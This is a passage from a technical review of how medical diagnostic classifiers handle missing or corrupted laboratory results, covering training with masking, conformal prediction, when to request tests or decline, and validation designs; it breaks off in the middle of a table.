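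Yavuz and colleagues trained a transformer, a kind of neural network that represents each feature separately and learns which ones to combine. If a result is missing, the network leaves that feature out of the calculation. During training, they also hid a random selection of each patient's features, from none up to half, and changed the selection on every pass through the data.

Yavuz and colleagues trained the model on 470 patients with a type of lung cancer, using 197 genetic features. They then tested it on 102 patients from a US centre that had measured only 22 of those features, so 175 (89%) were missing. They trained five versions of each model on different parts of the data, and the ensemble averages their predictions for each patient. The table gives the C-index, a ranking measure on which random guesses score 0.5.

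| Model | C-index, ensemble | C-index, average of the five versions |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT with masking | 0.570 | 0.537 |
| SHIFT without masking | 0.555 | 0.510 |
| Cox model with average filling | 0.570 | 0.545 |
| Random survival forest with average filling | 0.553 | 0.554 |
| DeepSurv (a neural network) with average filling | 0.551 | 0.558 |

All of these models rank patients only slightly better than chance. Masking improved SHIFT, but the ensemble only matched a Cox model (a standard method from 1972) that used each feature's average in place of missing values. On average, the five versions of SHIFT did worse than all three alternatives.

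Training on all 197 features seems to have helped. When the researchers trained the other models on only the 22 shared features, the best ensemble scored 0.528. But the Cox model with missing values filled in by averages also gained from the extra features, so the benefit doesn't depend on masking.

Masking also tended to improve results when no features were missing. For patients with glioblastoma, a brain cancer, the ensemble's C-index rose from 0.548 to 0.583 in one outside group and from 0.501 to 0.567 in another. Yavuz and colleagues think that masking keeps the model from depending on a fixed set of features. But the C-index for held-out patients from the training group fell slightly, from 0.549 to 0.533.

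More masking wasn't always better. Yavuz and colleagues chose a maximum of half the features because it performed most consistently across the patient groups, including the outside groups they used for testing. On held-out patients from the training group alone, a maximum of a quarter scored highest for both cancers, but that setting gave 0.559 in the US group, below the Cox model. Letting training hide every feature, which comes closer to the US centre's 89% loss, gave only 0.536.

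Yavuz and colleagues acknowledge that their outside groups were small, that they didn't test all the differences for statistical significance, and that they measured only ranking. They also point out that they masked features at random, while the sets of genes that hospitals leave out may follow fixed patterns.

### Deleting tests in realistic groups

Developers can list the groups of results that go missing together in practice, such as everything in a metabolic panel or everything measured on one analyser, and delete a whole group at a time during training. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) cites Sperrin and colleagues, who argue that a prediction model should perform well on the incomplete data it will actually receive. This argument favours training with the same kind of missingness.

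The closest recent work deals with whole types of data, such as scans, rather than groups of laboratory results. Each type is called a modality, and modality dropout deletes entire modalities at random during training. *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (Mendes, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which training with missing modalities improved models that combine text and images, on both complete and incomplete data.

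Mendes and colleagues note that modality dropout assumes complete training data. That would suit the team in Dekel and colleagues' example, but not most hospitals. In Mendes and colleagues' lung cancer dataset, only 71 of 1,365 patients had a CT scan and 33 had a PET scan. Their transformers are therefore trained on incomplete records and leave missing items out of the calculation. A model that treats each result as a separate input can leave out one missing result and still use the others from the same source, while a model that combines a whole source into one input can only leave out the entire source. The researchers found that missing data still heavily affected predictions across three cancer datasets.

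*Pan-FM* (2026) combines group masking with the idea of an adversary. It describes a model that learns from several organ systems. Ordinary training made the model rely heavily on a few dominant organs, and its performance fell sharply when data on those organs were missing. The revised training identifies the organs the model relies on most and hides their data more often, so that the model has to learn from the others.

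A noise budget is poorly suited to describing groups of tests that go missing together. Suppose a 20-test panel includes five tests that are ordered together and often go missing together. If every test has a value of 1, the budget must be at least 5 to cover the loss of that group. But a budget of 5 lets the adversary delete any five tests, which allows 15,504 combinations instead of one. The classifier then loses accuracy by guarding against losses that may never happen.

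Developers could avoid this by giving the adversary a list of realistic groups of tests instead of a budget. With ten groups and 1,000 patients, the linear program would have only about 11,000 conditions, including those for complete panels, so the dual would be unnecessary. The limit on errors would hold for any hospital that lost at most one listed group per patient, whatever the reason.

Globerson and Roweis also considered an adversary that deletes the same features from every patient, much as a broken analyser does. This version is less pessimistic, but they found it impractical when there were many possible deletions, as with images. A panel of 10 tests has only 45 possible pairs to delete, so the calculation could be manageable for many diagnostic classifiers.

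Ordinary worst-group training also has the drawback of concentrating on patients it can't do much for. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) try to correct this in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*. They group patients by the combination of tests each received. Some combinations contain little information about the disease, so even the best model makes many errors on those patients.

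Suppose a classifier has an average loss of 0.20 on patients with a full panel, where the best achievable is 0.10, and 0.50 on patients who lack the key test, where the best achievable is 0.48. Ordinary worst-group training concentrates on the second group because its loss is higher, but can reduce that loss by at most 0.02. Konti and colleagues instead minimise the largest gap between a group's loss and an estimate of its best achievable loss, so their training would concentrate on the first group, where the gap is 0.10. They estimate the best achievable loss by training a separate model on each group and testing it on held-out patients. These estimates are less reliable for groups with few patients.

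On medical datasets, the full method reduced the loss in the worst group by 79% in the best case, compared with existing methods. The full method also shares information between groups that have no tests in common. It reportedly does better when groups differ in their best achievable loss, or when some groups are too small to train a good model on their own.

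## When should the system ask for a test or decline to answer?

The methods in the last two sections all produce a prediction. For the patient with B = 0.5, C = 0.5 and no result for test A, the best available estimate of risk is 0.45, but measuring A could move it to between about 0.10 and 0.84. The software could show the 0.45 with its uncertainty, request test A, or give no prediction. The best choice depends on why the result is missing and what the doctor would do next.

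### Listing the diagnoses that remain possible

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible diagnoses. Developers choose the coverage, which is how often the set should contain the correct diagnosis, such as 90% of the time. The method works with any classifier but needs a calibration set, a group of patients with known diagnoses whose data the developers didn't use for training.

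1. For each calibration patient, the developers take the probability that the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
2. They sort the scores. With 99 patients and a target of 90%, they take the 90th smallest score as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.75.
3. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis that would score 0.75 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.25.

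If a breathless patient has probabilities of 0.60 for pneumonia, 0.30 for heart failure and 0.10 for a blood clot in the lung, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. The guarantee relies on the new patient being drawn from the same population as the 99 calibration patients. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The classifier's probabilities don't have to be accurate, but a poor classifier produces larger sets.

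With the same cut-off, the three-test patient's set would contain only "ill" when the panel is complete (0.88 against 0.12). Without test A, it would contain both "ill" and "healthy" (0.45 against 0.55), so the doctor could see that the available results don't settle the question.

*Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran et al., 2023) proves that the guarantee still holds when the software fills in missing results, provided that it treats calibration patients and new patients alike. This is true for almost any imputation method, regardless of why the results are missing.

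### Why the average can hide a failure

The 90% is an average over all patients. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have complete panels and their sets are right 92% of the time, while the other 100 lack a key test and their sets are right only 72% of the time. The sets are then right for 828 + 72 = 900 patients, or 90% overall.

Zaffran and colleagues explain the cause with a numerical outcome, for which the software gives an interval instead of a set. Suppose the three-test score predicts such an outcome with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. A 90% interval has to be 3.3 units wide with a complete panel and 5.9 units wide without test A, because A has a large weight and B and C only partly determine it. Without B, which has half A's weight, it has to be 4.1 units wide. If the software used the complete-panel width for patients who lack A, their intervals would contain the true outcome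 only 64% of the time.

Zaffran and colleagues argue that it is unfair for a patient to get a less reliable interval because of missing results, even when the results are missing completely at random and the patient was just unlucky. Missing results can also reflect which hospital treated the patient, and therefore where the patient lives and how wealthy the area is.

One study tested its methods on 28,855 trauma patients, predicting platelet count on arrival at hospital from seven features. Standard conformal prediction achieved more than 90% coverage on average, but less than 90% for patients with all seven features recorded. A guarantee that holds on average can therefore fail even for patients with complete panels. The comparison excluded seven patterns of missing data that each had 200 or fewer patients, so it provides little evidence about rare patterns.

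### What a guarantee for each pattern requires

Developers could calibrate separately for each missingness pattern. This requires no assumption about why results are missing, but for a 90% target, each pattern needs at least nine calibration patients before the method can rule out any diagnosis. In the North Carolina study of hospitalisation, some patterns had only one patient.

Zaffran and colleagues instead make calibration patients' records resemble the new patient's. If the new patient lacks only A, the software takes the calibration patients who have both B and C, deletes any result for A from their records, and calculates the cut-off from the resulting scores. A second version also keeps calibration patients who lack B or C. It uses more of the data but tends to give wider intervals than necessary.

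Patients whose doctors chose not to order A may differ from patients whose A result was deleted. The proof therefore assumes that results are missing completely at random and that missingness gives no further information about the outcome once all the true results are known. In the Bordeaux trauma data, for example, severe injury affected 21.7% of all patients but 40% of those with no value for the oxygen feature. Suppose the software used only this feature and had a coverage target of 75%. After deleting the oxygen value from everyone's record, it would accept the set "no severe injury" because that set is right for 78% of all patients. The set would be right for only 60% of the patients who really lacked the value.

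The system has to make some assumption about missingness. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* (Zaffran, Josse and colleagues, 2024) proves that a method that guarantees 90% coverage for every pattern of missing results, under any missingness mechanism, must usually list every possible answer for patterns it has almost never seen. This is still true if we assume only that missingness is unrelated to the test results, or only that it adds no information about the outcome. The paper's own method, which also handles diagnoses, relies on both assumptions for its proof. In simulations, it kept its coverage in 16 settings where missingness depended on the test results, but lost coverage when missingness carried extra information about the outcome, unless the imputation was accurate enough. Missingness can carry such information when a doctor's suspicion affects which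 tests are ordered.

*Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) proves coverage only when results are missing completely at random, but in its simulations coverage held under all three classes of missingness mechanism.

Fan, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, claim a guarantee for every pattern of missing results, whatever caused them to be missing. They fill the gaps in the calibration records, delete from those records the results that the new patient lacks, and then give more weight to the calibration patients who most resemble real patients with that pattern. The guarantee depends on the right weights, which developers have to estimate. Rare patterns remain difficult because developers have few real patients from whom to estimate the weights.

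In *Beyond Imputation*, a later paper by much the same group, Fan, Vo and colleagues (2026) prove exact coverage for all patients who lack a given test, taken together, and for each missingness pattern that occurs in the calibration set. For other patterns, the guarantee is approximate. They tested the approximate version of their method on predicting the length of intensive care stays, with 300 features and 50 missingness patterns among the test patients. Coverage fell short of 90% by less than half a percentage point on average across patterns. But it was below 85% for a few patterns, which appeared only about 1.6 times on average among the 1,000 calibration patients.

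All of these guarantees fail if the reasons for missing results change after calibration. In the hospital where doctors chose whom to test, 2.7% of untested patients were ill, so the set "healthy" was right for 97.3% of them and would have met a 95% guarantee. At the clinic where half the patients had no coverage for the test, the same set would not meet that guarantee, because it would be right for 93.1% of untested patients and only 90% of those without coverage.

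Even at the hospital, a prediction set containing only "healthy" is wrong for all 20 ill people among the untested. When a disease is rare, a system can reach high coverage without ever listing it. Developers can prevent this by calibrating separately on ill and healthy patients, so that the set must include "ill" for 90% of ill patients.

Doctors may also not know what to do with a statement of uncertainty. Kappen and colleagues ran a trial in Utrecht with 79 anaesthesia doctors and over 12,000 patients, in which only one group of doctors saw each patient's predicted risk of nausea after surgery. Those doctors prescribed more preventive drugs, but their patients had no less nausea. In a later study, the software also recommended a treatment, and both prescribing and outcomes improved. That study compared periods before and after the change, so something else may have contributed, and doctors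 weren't shown uncertainty in either study. Still, a list of two diagnoses leaves more work to the doctor than a single risk does, and naming a test that could distinguish them gives the doctor a next step.

### What a missing test is worth

A test is worth requesting if its result is likely to improve the decision by more than the test costs:

value of a test = expected harm of deciding now − expected harm of deciding with the result − cost of the test

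The money, delay and any harm that the test involves are added up on the same scale as the harm from a wrong decision. Suppose failing to treat an ill patient does 10 units of harm, and so does treating a healthy one. The doctor should then treat any patient whose risk is above 0.5. The patient without test A has a risk of 0.45, so the best decision for now is not to treat. The table uses the five equally likely values of A from the section on imputation.

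| Possible value of A | Risk | Harm if the doctor doesn't treat | Harm after the best decision | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.58 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| −0.01 | 0.26 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 0.38 | 0.44 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 0.76 | 0.63 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 1.33 | 0.84 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| Average | 0.45 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

If the test costs 0.5 units, its net value is about 1.4, so the software should request it. All the benefit comes from the two results that would change the decision.

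For a patient with B = −0.5 and C = −0.5, the same test has almost no value. The risk without A is 0.05, and even the highest of the five likely values of A would raise it only to about 0.14. The result would make the risk estimate more precise, but the doctor wouldn't treat the patient at either risk. Software that requests every missing result would waste money on such patients and draw their blood unnecessarily.

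The calculation needs accurate risks and a realistic range for A. If the range is based on tested patients, the software can overstate how useful the test would be for patients whom doctors chose not to test. When several results are missing, the software can calculate how useful each test would be on its own, but it may overlook two tests that are useful only together.

### When nobody can supply the test

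The calculation above assumes that a request produces a result. If there is only a 20% chance that the result arrives in time, the expected improvement falls from 1.9 to about 0.4. That is less than the cost of 0.5, if the hospital bears the cost whether or not the result arrives. When the analyser is broken or the patient can't pay for an uncovered test, the chance may be close to zero, in which case repeated requests only take up the doctor's time.

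The software should instead make the most useful request that someone can fulfil. Suppose a bedside device can't measure A exactly but can report whether A is high (one of the top two values in the table) or low. If the device were always right, it would reduce the expected harm as much as test A does, because the treatment decision depends only on whether A is high or low. If it is right 80% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the disease, it reduces the expected harm by about 0.9 units, half as much as test A.

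A useful substitute depends on why the result is missing:

| Why the result is missing | What the software could request |
|---|---|
| The insurer won't pay | A covered test that provides similar information, or a note from the doctor explaining how the result would change treatment |
| The analyser is down | The same measurement from a bedside machine or another laboratory |
| The test is still running | No new test, only a fresh prediction when the result arrives |
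| Another hospital has the result | The patient's earlier record |
| The laboratory withheld a contaminated sample | A new sample, taken away from the infusion |

Sometimes the system can estimate a missing value from other information already in the record. When the software in Utrecht couldn't read the type of operation, Kappen and colleagues had it estimate the type from the surgical department, such as gynaecology or vascular surgery.

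### A language model that asks follow-up questions

In *MedClarify*, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) studied how missing information affects large language models that propose diagnoses from a written description of a patient. They sorted the details of each of 469 published teaching and exam cases into six categories. They then removed one category at a time and measured how often the model's top diagnosis was still correct. Their main model was Llama 3.3-70B.

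| Category removed | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Laboratory results | −19.8 |
| Imaging results | −16.6 |
| Symptoms | −7.2 |
| Physical examination | −7.1 |

Some cases lacked a category to begin with. If these cases are included, the averages understate the loss in cases that had the category before it was removed.

MedClarify, a system built around a language model, asks questions to recover missing information. The model lists possible diagnoses with a confidence for each and proposes questions that could confirm or refute them. The software selects the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most, treating confusion between closely related diseases as less serious than confusion between unrelated ones. After each answer, it updates the confidences and repeats the process.

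On the 170 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz, with laboratory results removed, MedClarify was 11.5 points more accurate than the same model when it asked no questions, and 9.8 points more accurate than a version that asked questions without MedClarify's method of selecting them. With imaging removed, the gains were 23.7 and 22.8 points. The 11.5-point gain can't be treated as a share of the 19.8-point loss, because the loss is an average over all three collections of cases.

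In a harder test, Wong and colleagues removed all six categories at once. They report that the top diagnosis was right in about 16% of cases without questions, 38% with ordinary questions and 43% with MedClarify. Ordinary questions accounted for most of the gain, and even with MedClarify, more than half of the final diagnoses were wrong. On one collection of cases, the selection method added 4.9 points with Llama but only 2.3 with the newer GPT-5.1. All the models they tested are older than today's leading systems, so the losses and gains may now be different.

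The experiment provides little evidence about tests that nobody has done. A second language model played the patient and answered from the case file, so the missing information already existed and each question could uncover some of it without a new test. A real patient usually can't report a blood count that no laboratory has measured. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated patients gave clear yes-or-no answers, and that they didn't assess whether the questions were clinically appropriate. MedClarify also chooses questions by how much they reduce uncertainty, not by whether the answer would change treatment. It might therefore ask about a detail like test A in the patient whose risk is already 0.05.

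### Who loses when the software declines

A rule that gives predictions only for complete panels can exclude patients based on their insurance, even though it seems cautious. At the clinic where half of the 1,000 patients have no coverage for the test, such a rule gives predictions to 130 patients, all of them covered. Each half includes 50 ill patients, but the software gives predictions to 40 of those with coverage and none of those without it. Its accuracy among patients who receive predictions would still look excellent.

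Giving everyone a prediction can be worse than declining to answer. The model trained at the hospital assigns a risk of 2.7% to the patients without coverage, whose true rate of disease is 10%. The table compares four policies for these 500 patients if the clinic refers everyone with a displayed risk above 5%. We assume that when the software declines, doctors refer the patients they would have tested, who include 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy.

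| What the software does | Ill patients referred (of 50) | Healthy patients referred (of 450) |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the hospital model's risk, 2.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Declines, and doctors use their own judgement | 40 | 90 |
| Shows the rate for all patients, 10% | 50 | 450 |
| Uses the order that the insurer refused | 40 | 90 |

Declining to answer does much better than showing 2.7%, because the doctors can see signs of illness that aren't available to the model. But if they take a blank screen to mean nothing is wrong, the result is the same as in the first row.

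The last policy gives these patients a useful prediction without the test. If the doctor enters an order and the insurer blocks it, the software can record that the doctor wanted the test. Patients with a blocked order have a risk of 30.8%, and the others have a risk of 2.7%. This works only if doctors still enter orders they expect the insurer to block.

The system should decline when the expected harm of its best decision is greater than the burden of handing the case to someone else. This rule is better than requiring a complete panel. Suppose a specialist's review counts as 2 units on the earlier scale. The patient with a risk of 0.45 and no result for A has an expected harm of 4.5, so the software should decline unless it can get the test. The patient with a risk of 0.05 also lacks A but has an expected harm of 0.5, so the software can answer. A patient with a risk of 0.5 should go to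 the specialist even if the panel is complete.

This rule still relies on the predicted risk, so it would not have stopped the software from showing a 2.7% risk to the patients without coverage, because a risk that low looks safe. The software also needs a criterion for declining that doesn't depend on its own prediction, such as whether results are missing in a pattern or for a reason that never occurred in training.

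### What two tools do with missing inputs

QRISK3, the successor to the British cardiovascular score whose first version mishandled cholesterol, can calculate risk when some measurements are missing. Its public online calculator lets people leave their cholesterol ratio, blood pressure, height and weight blank. It substitutes estimates based on characteristics such as age and sex, and notes this on the result. A score based on estimates can't show that a person's cholesterol is unusually high, but it can help doctors decide whom to measure. English guidelines advise family doctors to estimate risk from existing records, then invite the patients with the highest estimates for a full assessment.

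The Sepsis ImmunoScore, a US tool, can request tests and can decline. It estimates whether an adult in hospital has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or will develop it within 24 hours. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, a page that reproduces the regulator's decision summary, lists up to 22 inputs. Twelve are required:

- blood pressure (two readings), temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen
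- white cell count and platelet count
- blood urea nitrogen and creatinine, which reflect kidney function
- procalcitonin and C-reactive protein, which rise with infection or inflammation

The other ten inputs, which include age, sodium, potassium and lactate, are optional. If one is missing, the software estimates it from the available inputs, using a set of decision trees specific to that input.

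The division between required and optional tests partly follows how hospitals order them. Creatinine is required and potassium is optional, but both come from the same metabolic panel, so a patient with one will usually have the other. Albumin and bilirubin come only with a larger version of that panel, and lactate is a separate test. These three are therefore the most likely to need estimating, and they are the three tests recommended on the summary's example screen.

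The software shows that screen while it waits for results. The screen separates tests the doctor still has to order from those already in progress, and marks each as required or recommended. After three and a half hours without a required result, it shows "No Result" and lists what is missing. When a score appears, the display lists the inputs that were unavailable.

The rule is hard to meet because it requires procalcitonin and C-reactive protein, which the hospitals that supplied the development data didn't routinely measure. The developers therefore had frozen blood samples tested for both. A hospital that adopts the tool has to add both tests for every patient who needs a score, and a patient missing either result receives no score, even if the rest of the panel is complete.

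Access also depends on whether the doctor has ordered a blood culture, because the tool is meant only for patients with suspected sepsis and such an order. During the 2024 shortage of culture bottles, a patient whose doctor did not order a culture would have fallen outside the tool's intended use, even with all 22 inputs available.

FDA (2024) authorised the tool in an order that lists missing inputs as a risk to health, because they could lead to delayed or ineffective treatment. Makers of this type of sepsis software must analyse the effect of missing inputs and describe situations where the device may not perform as expected. The order doesn't specify which inputs a maker must require or how many it may estimate.

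Requiring an input also doesn't ensure that its value is right. A platelet count from a diluted sample is wrong but still satisfies the ImmunoScore's rule.

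## How should a classifier be validated for incomplete and corrupted panels?

Validating a classifier means measuring how well it predicts diagnoses that researchers already know. Some patients in the validation data will lack test results. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues found in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) that researchers should handle these missing results exactly as the software will when doctors use it.

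Suppose a test is positive in 60% of ill patients, and a classifier predicts illness whenever the test is positive. If half of the results go missing at random and the hospital's software treats a missing result as negative, the classifier will catch 30% of ill patients. Researchers might validate it after filling the gaps by multiple imputation with the diagnosis included in the imputation model, which is the standard advice for medical research. About 60% of the ill patients with a missing result would then be assigned a positive one, so the estimated sensitivity would be 60%, twice the sensitivity in use. The estimate is higher because imputation estimates how the classifier would perform if no results were missing.

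### Matching the validation to the software

Tsvetanova and colleagues simulated patients with two features and an outcome that affected 20% of them. One feature was always available, and the other was missing for 10%, 20% or 50% of patients. Whether it was missing could be random or could depend on various combinations of the other feature, the missing value and the outcome. This mechanism could change between development and validation. Together with changes to the features themselves, these variations gave 600 scenarios. The researchers ran each scenario 100 times, with 100,000 patients for development and 100,000 for validation.

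The simulation study measured two kinds of failure. Model degradation is the difference in performance between the fitted model and the true model (the formula that generated the simulated outcomes) when both use the same method for handling missing values. Validation bias is the difference between the performance researchers estimate and the performance in use. The table lists the methods that generally kept both small.

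| What the software does about a gap | Method for development and validation |
|---|---|
| Gives no prediction without a complete panel | Multiple imputation with the outcome, or truly complete data |
| Inserts the average | Average filling |
| Inserts a regression estimate | Regression imputation |
| Draws several values without using the outcome | Multiple imputation without the outcome |
| Switches to a pattern submodel | Pattern submodels |

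The approach in the first row fails when a result's absence depends on its value. In those scenarios, no method of filling in missing results gave an unbiased estimate of performance on complete panels, although one example in the paper, in which the mechanism changed after development, contradicts this. In the other rows, a few mismatched combinations gave nearly unbiased estimates under some mechanisms, but none did so in general.

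Validation bias depended mainly on how the researchers filled in missing values during validation, and much less on how the developers had built the model. A hospital validating someone else's classifier should therefore fill in missing values the way its own software will, even if the developers used another method. Tsvetanova and colleagues cite QRISK as a mismatch, because its developers used multiple imputation that included the outcome, but the deployed tool fills in averages. They suggest that a tool meant for both complete and incomplete records would ideally have a separate model for each.

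Part of the main finding is true by definition. Nothing was deployed, and the researchers treated the matched method's performance in the validation data as the performance in use, so its bias had to be zero. The simulation is mainly useful for showing how rarely another method gives the same answer. It also assumes that the validation patients are representative of future patients, including in why their results are missing.

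A repeat of the comparison used records of 6,600 patients who had lung surgery in Manchester or Liverpool, of whom 204 (3.1%) died within 90 days. The models predicted those deaths from 12 features. A measure of how well the lungs absorb gas was missing for 1,208 patients, and creatinine and body mass index were each missing for about 600. For software that would use regression or multiple imputation, validating with either one gave close estimates, while filling in averages, using pattern submodels or dropping incomplete patients gave quite large errors. For software that would use pattern submodels, only validating with pattern submodels gave a good estimate.

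Some mismatches did less harm here than in the simulation. When developers had used average filling to build the model and the software would use it too, most other validation methods gave nearly the same answer. The registry had already removed every variable with more than 20% missing values, which may have made the methods look more alike than they would on ordinary hospital records.

Researchers with data from only one hospital often validate by bootstrapping. They draw patients at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, build a model on that sample, and compare its performance there with its performance on the original dataset. They then subtract the average drop over many samples from the model's apparent performance. Mi and colleagues argue that researchers must draw each sample before filling in its missing results. If they fill in the whole dataset first, the patients used for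 testing influence the values used for training, and the model can look better than it is.

### Why one overall score misleads

Even a correctly matched validation can mislead if it reports a single number. Suppose classifier 1 has a sensitivity of 0.90 with a full panel, 0.75 with one test absent and 0.50 with two absent. Classifier 2 is less sensitive on full panels but loses less sensitivity when tests are absent. Both raise the same number of false alarms.

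| Tests absent | Ill patients at the hospital | Ill patients at the clinic | Sensitivity, classifier 1 | Sensitivity, classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One | 20% | 40% | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Two | 10% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Overall, hospital | | | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Overall, clinic | | | 0.72 | 0.78 |

In a validation at the hospital, classifier 1 would perform better than classifier 2, missing 17 of every 100 ill patients. At the clinic, the same classifier would miss 28 of every 100, while classifier 2 would miss 22.

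The clinic can use the separate sensitivities to estimate its own overall sensitivity before it installs the classifier. Until it has diagnoses, it has to estimate how its ill patients divide between the three rows. The calculation also assumes that patients missing the same tests are alike at both sites. If the hospital's patients lack a test because they looked well and the clinic's lack it because of their insurance, the clinic has to measure its own sensitivity.

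Separate figures for each group require many more patients. If only 10 ill patients lack two tests and the classifier finds five of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 0.24 to 0.76. With 100 such patients and the same sensitivity, it runs from 0.40 to 0.60. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) mention a common recommendation of at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, and warn that even larger samples can give imprecise estimates. At the hospital above, getting 100 ill patients in the smallest group requires 1,000 ill patients in total, or 10,000 patients if 10% are ill.

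### Seven ways to test for missing and wrong results

Developers can create gaps and errors in existing records, or they can test the classifier where real ones occur.

| Test design | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | How performance falls as more results go missing, and which tests matter most | The harm from results that go missing together or for a reason |
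| Worst-case deletion | A limit on errors for any loss up to a set size | How often such losses happen |
| Replaying real missingness patterns | Performance with realistic combinations of missing results | Performance for patients whom doctors chose not to test |
| Removing blocks by cause | The effect of a known event, such as an analyser breakdown | The effect of causes that nobody listed |
| Simulated dilution | How many decisions a diluted sample would change | How often dilution happens, or the effect of other faults |
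| External validation | Performance at another site with its own patients and gaps | Which difference between the sites caused a change |
| Silent running | Whether the live software receives the right results in time | What doctors will do once they see the predictions |

Deleting results at random is an easy and useful first check. Developers delete 5%, 10%, 20% and so on of the results and plot the classifier's performance against the share deleted. They should then delete each test by itself, because losing one particular test may harm performance even if losing any other does not.

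To test worst-case deletion on a 20-test panel, developers can try all 211 ways to lose up to two results per patient, including no loss. One version, like the experiments of Dekel and colleagues, counts a patient as an error if any combination leads to a wrong prediction. A milder version deletes the same two tests from every patient and looks for the most damaging pair. The hospital can also use the second version to identify which tests most need a backup machine.

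To replay real patterns of missing results, the developers take a patient with a complete panel and delete the results that a real patient with an incomplete panel is missing. This keeps the combinations of missing results that occur in practice. But patients with complete panels are a selected group. In the earlier hospital where doctors chose whom to test, 30.8% of the tested patients were ill, compared with 2.7% of the untested ones.

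Suppose developers replay the pattern "test missing" on tested patients by hiding their results. These patients have a risk of 30.8%, so a model that correctly gives untested patients a risk of 2.7% would appear to underestimate risk by a factor of 11. A model that gives 30.8% would appear perfectly calibrated but would overstate the risk of real untested patients by the same factor. Developers can reduce the problem by copying a pattern only onto patients similar in age, symptoms and urgency to those it came from. This corrects for recorded differences between the two groups, but not for anything the doctor noticed and didn't record. Replay therefore works best when the cause of the missing or corrupted results is unrelated to the patient's condition, and the classifier still needs testing on real incomplete panels.

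To remove blocks by cause, developers list events that make results go missing, such as those described earlier, and delete the results each event would affect. For an analyser breakdown, they delete every result measured on that machine. For a coverage rule, they delete one test from every patient with the affected insurance and diagnosis code. For slow tests, they use the time stamps to delete every result that arrived after the prediction time. This last check also identifies classifiers trained on results that new patients will not yet have at that time.

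To simulate dilution, developers choose a fluid and a mixture ratio, then adjust every result from the same blood draw to match. Ratios of 0.05, 0.10, 0.14 and 0.25 would cover mild contamination, the typical case in Maucione and colleagues' data and a more obvious case. The laboratory's own checks should run before the classifier, so that results from samples they would withhold are treated as missing. Developers can simulate mislabelled tubes by swapping whole samples between patients on the same ward.

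Validation should report the share of decisions that change among the contaminated samples. Suppose 2% of 5,000 patients have a diluted sample and dilution reverses a tenth of their predictions. That affects 10 patients, or 0.2% of the total, so overall accuracy would hardly change. Some of the supposedly clean samples will be contaminated, as in Maucione and colleagues' simulation.

External validation uses patients from another hospital, region or period. Debray and colleagues point out that randomly splitting one dataset doesn't count, because the two halves differ only by chance. For large datasets from several hospitals, they recommend internal-external cross-validation, in which researchers build the model on all hospitals but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for every hospital. The spread of results across hospitals matters as much as the average, because each hospital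 treats its patients and records their data in its own way. For testing how a classifier handles missing results, the most informative hospitals to include are those with different analysers, insurers and test-ordering practices.

In silent running, the software makes predictions for live patients but nobody sees them. This is the only design in the table that tests the real data connection. It would reveal, for example, if the bedside machine stored sodium under a name the classifier can't read. But doctors who can't see the predictions have no reason to change which tests they order, so Groenwold's concern about doctors learning which features a model uses can't be tested until the tool is in open use.

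### When the simulated gaps differ from the real ones

Two recent studies measured the effects of testing a classifier with the wrong kind of gap, though neither involved patients. In *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used 64 public datasets of measurements taken over time. They trained three classifiers on complete data, then removed 5% to 30% of the time points from the validation and test data, either at random or in one continuous block. They filled the gaps with straight lines between the neighbouring values, chose the classifier that did best in validation, and measured its balanced accuracy on the test data.

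Validating with the wrong kind of gap lowered performance by an average of 1.14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.51), with losses on 49 of the 64 datasets. There was no measurable loss with 5% of points missing, but the loss was 2.46 points with 30% missing. Most of the loss came from validating on blocks when the test data had scattered gaps, which lowered performance by 1.84 points. Validating on scattered gaps when the test data had blocks lowered it by 0.44 points, which could have been chance.

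The reason seems to be that one of the three candidates was usually the best on scattered gaps, and validating on blocks led the researchers to choose it less often. With other candidates, the harm could be larger or smaller. Even when both datasets had scattered gaps, validation failed to choose the best classifier 27% of the time.

In the same data, the pattern of gaps affected measured accuracy more than it affected the choice of classifier. The classifiers chosen on scattered gaps averaged 79.4% balanced accuracy on test data with scattered gaps and 67.4% on test data with blocks. A developer who validated on scattered gaps would often have picked a reasonable classifier for blocks, but would have overstated its accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Hospital results often go missing in groups, so validating with random deletion could similarly overstate a diagnostic classifier's accuracy.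 The size of the error on medical data is unknown. Zhao and colleagues studied single measurements over time, removed values only at random and trained only on complete data.

The second study, *Communication-constrained multiagent risk estimation* (Alzahrani, 2026), is mainly about combining predictions from several models, but its appendix tests the effect of missing features. It simulates adults with a sore throat, about 10% of whom have a streptococcal infection. In training, nine of the twelve features were each missing for a random 10% of patients. Alzahrani then raised the missing rate to about 30% in the test data under three mechanisms, without changing the patients or retraining the models. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better). Predicting the average risk for everyone scored 0.0897.

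| Model | 10% missing, as in training | 30%, at random | 30%, depending on recorded features | 30%, depending on the missing value |
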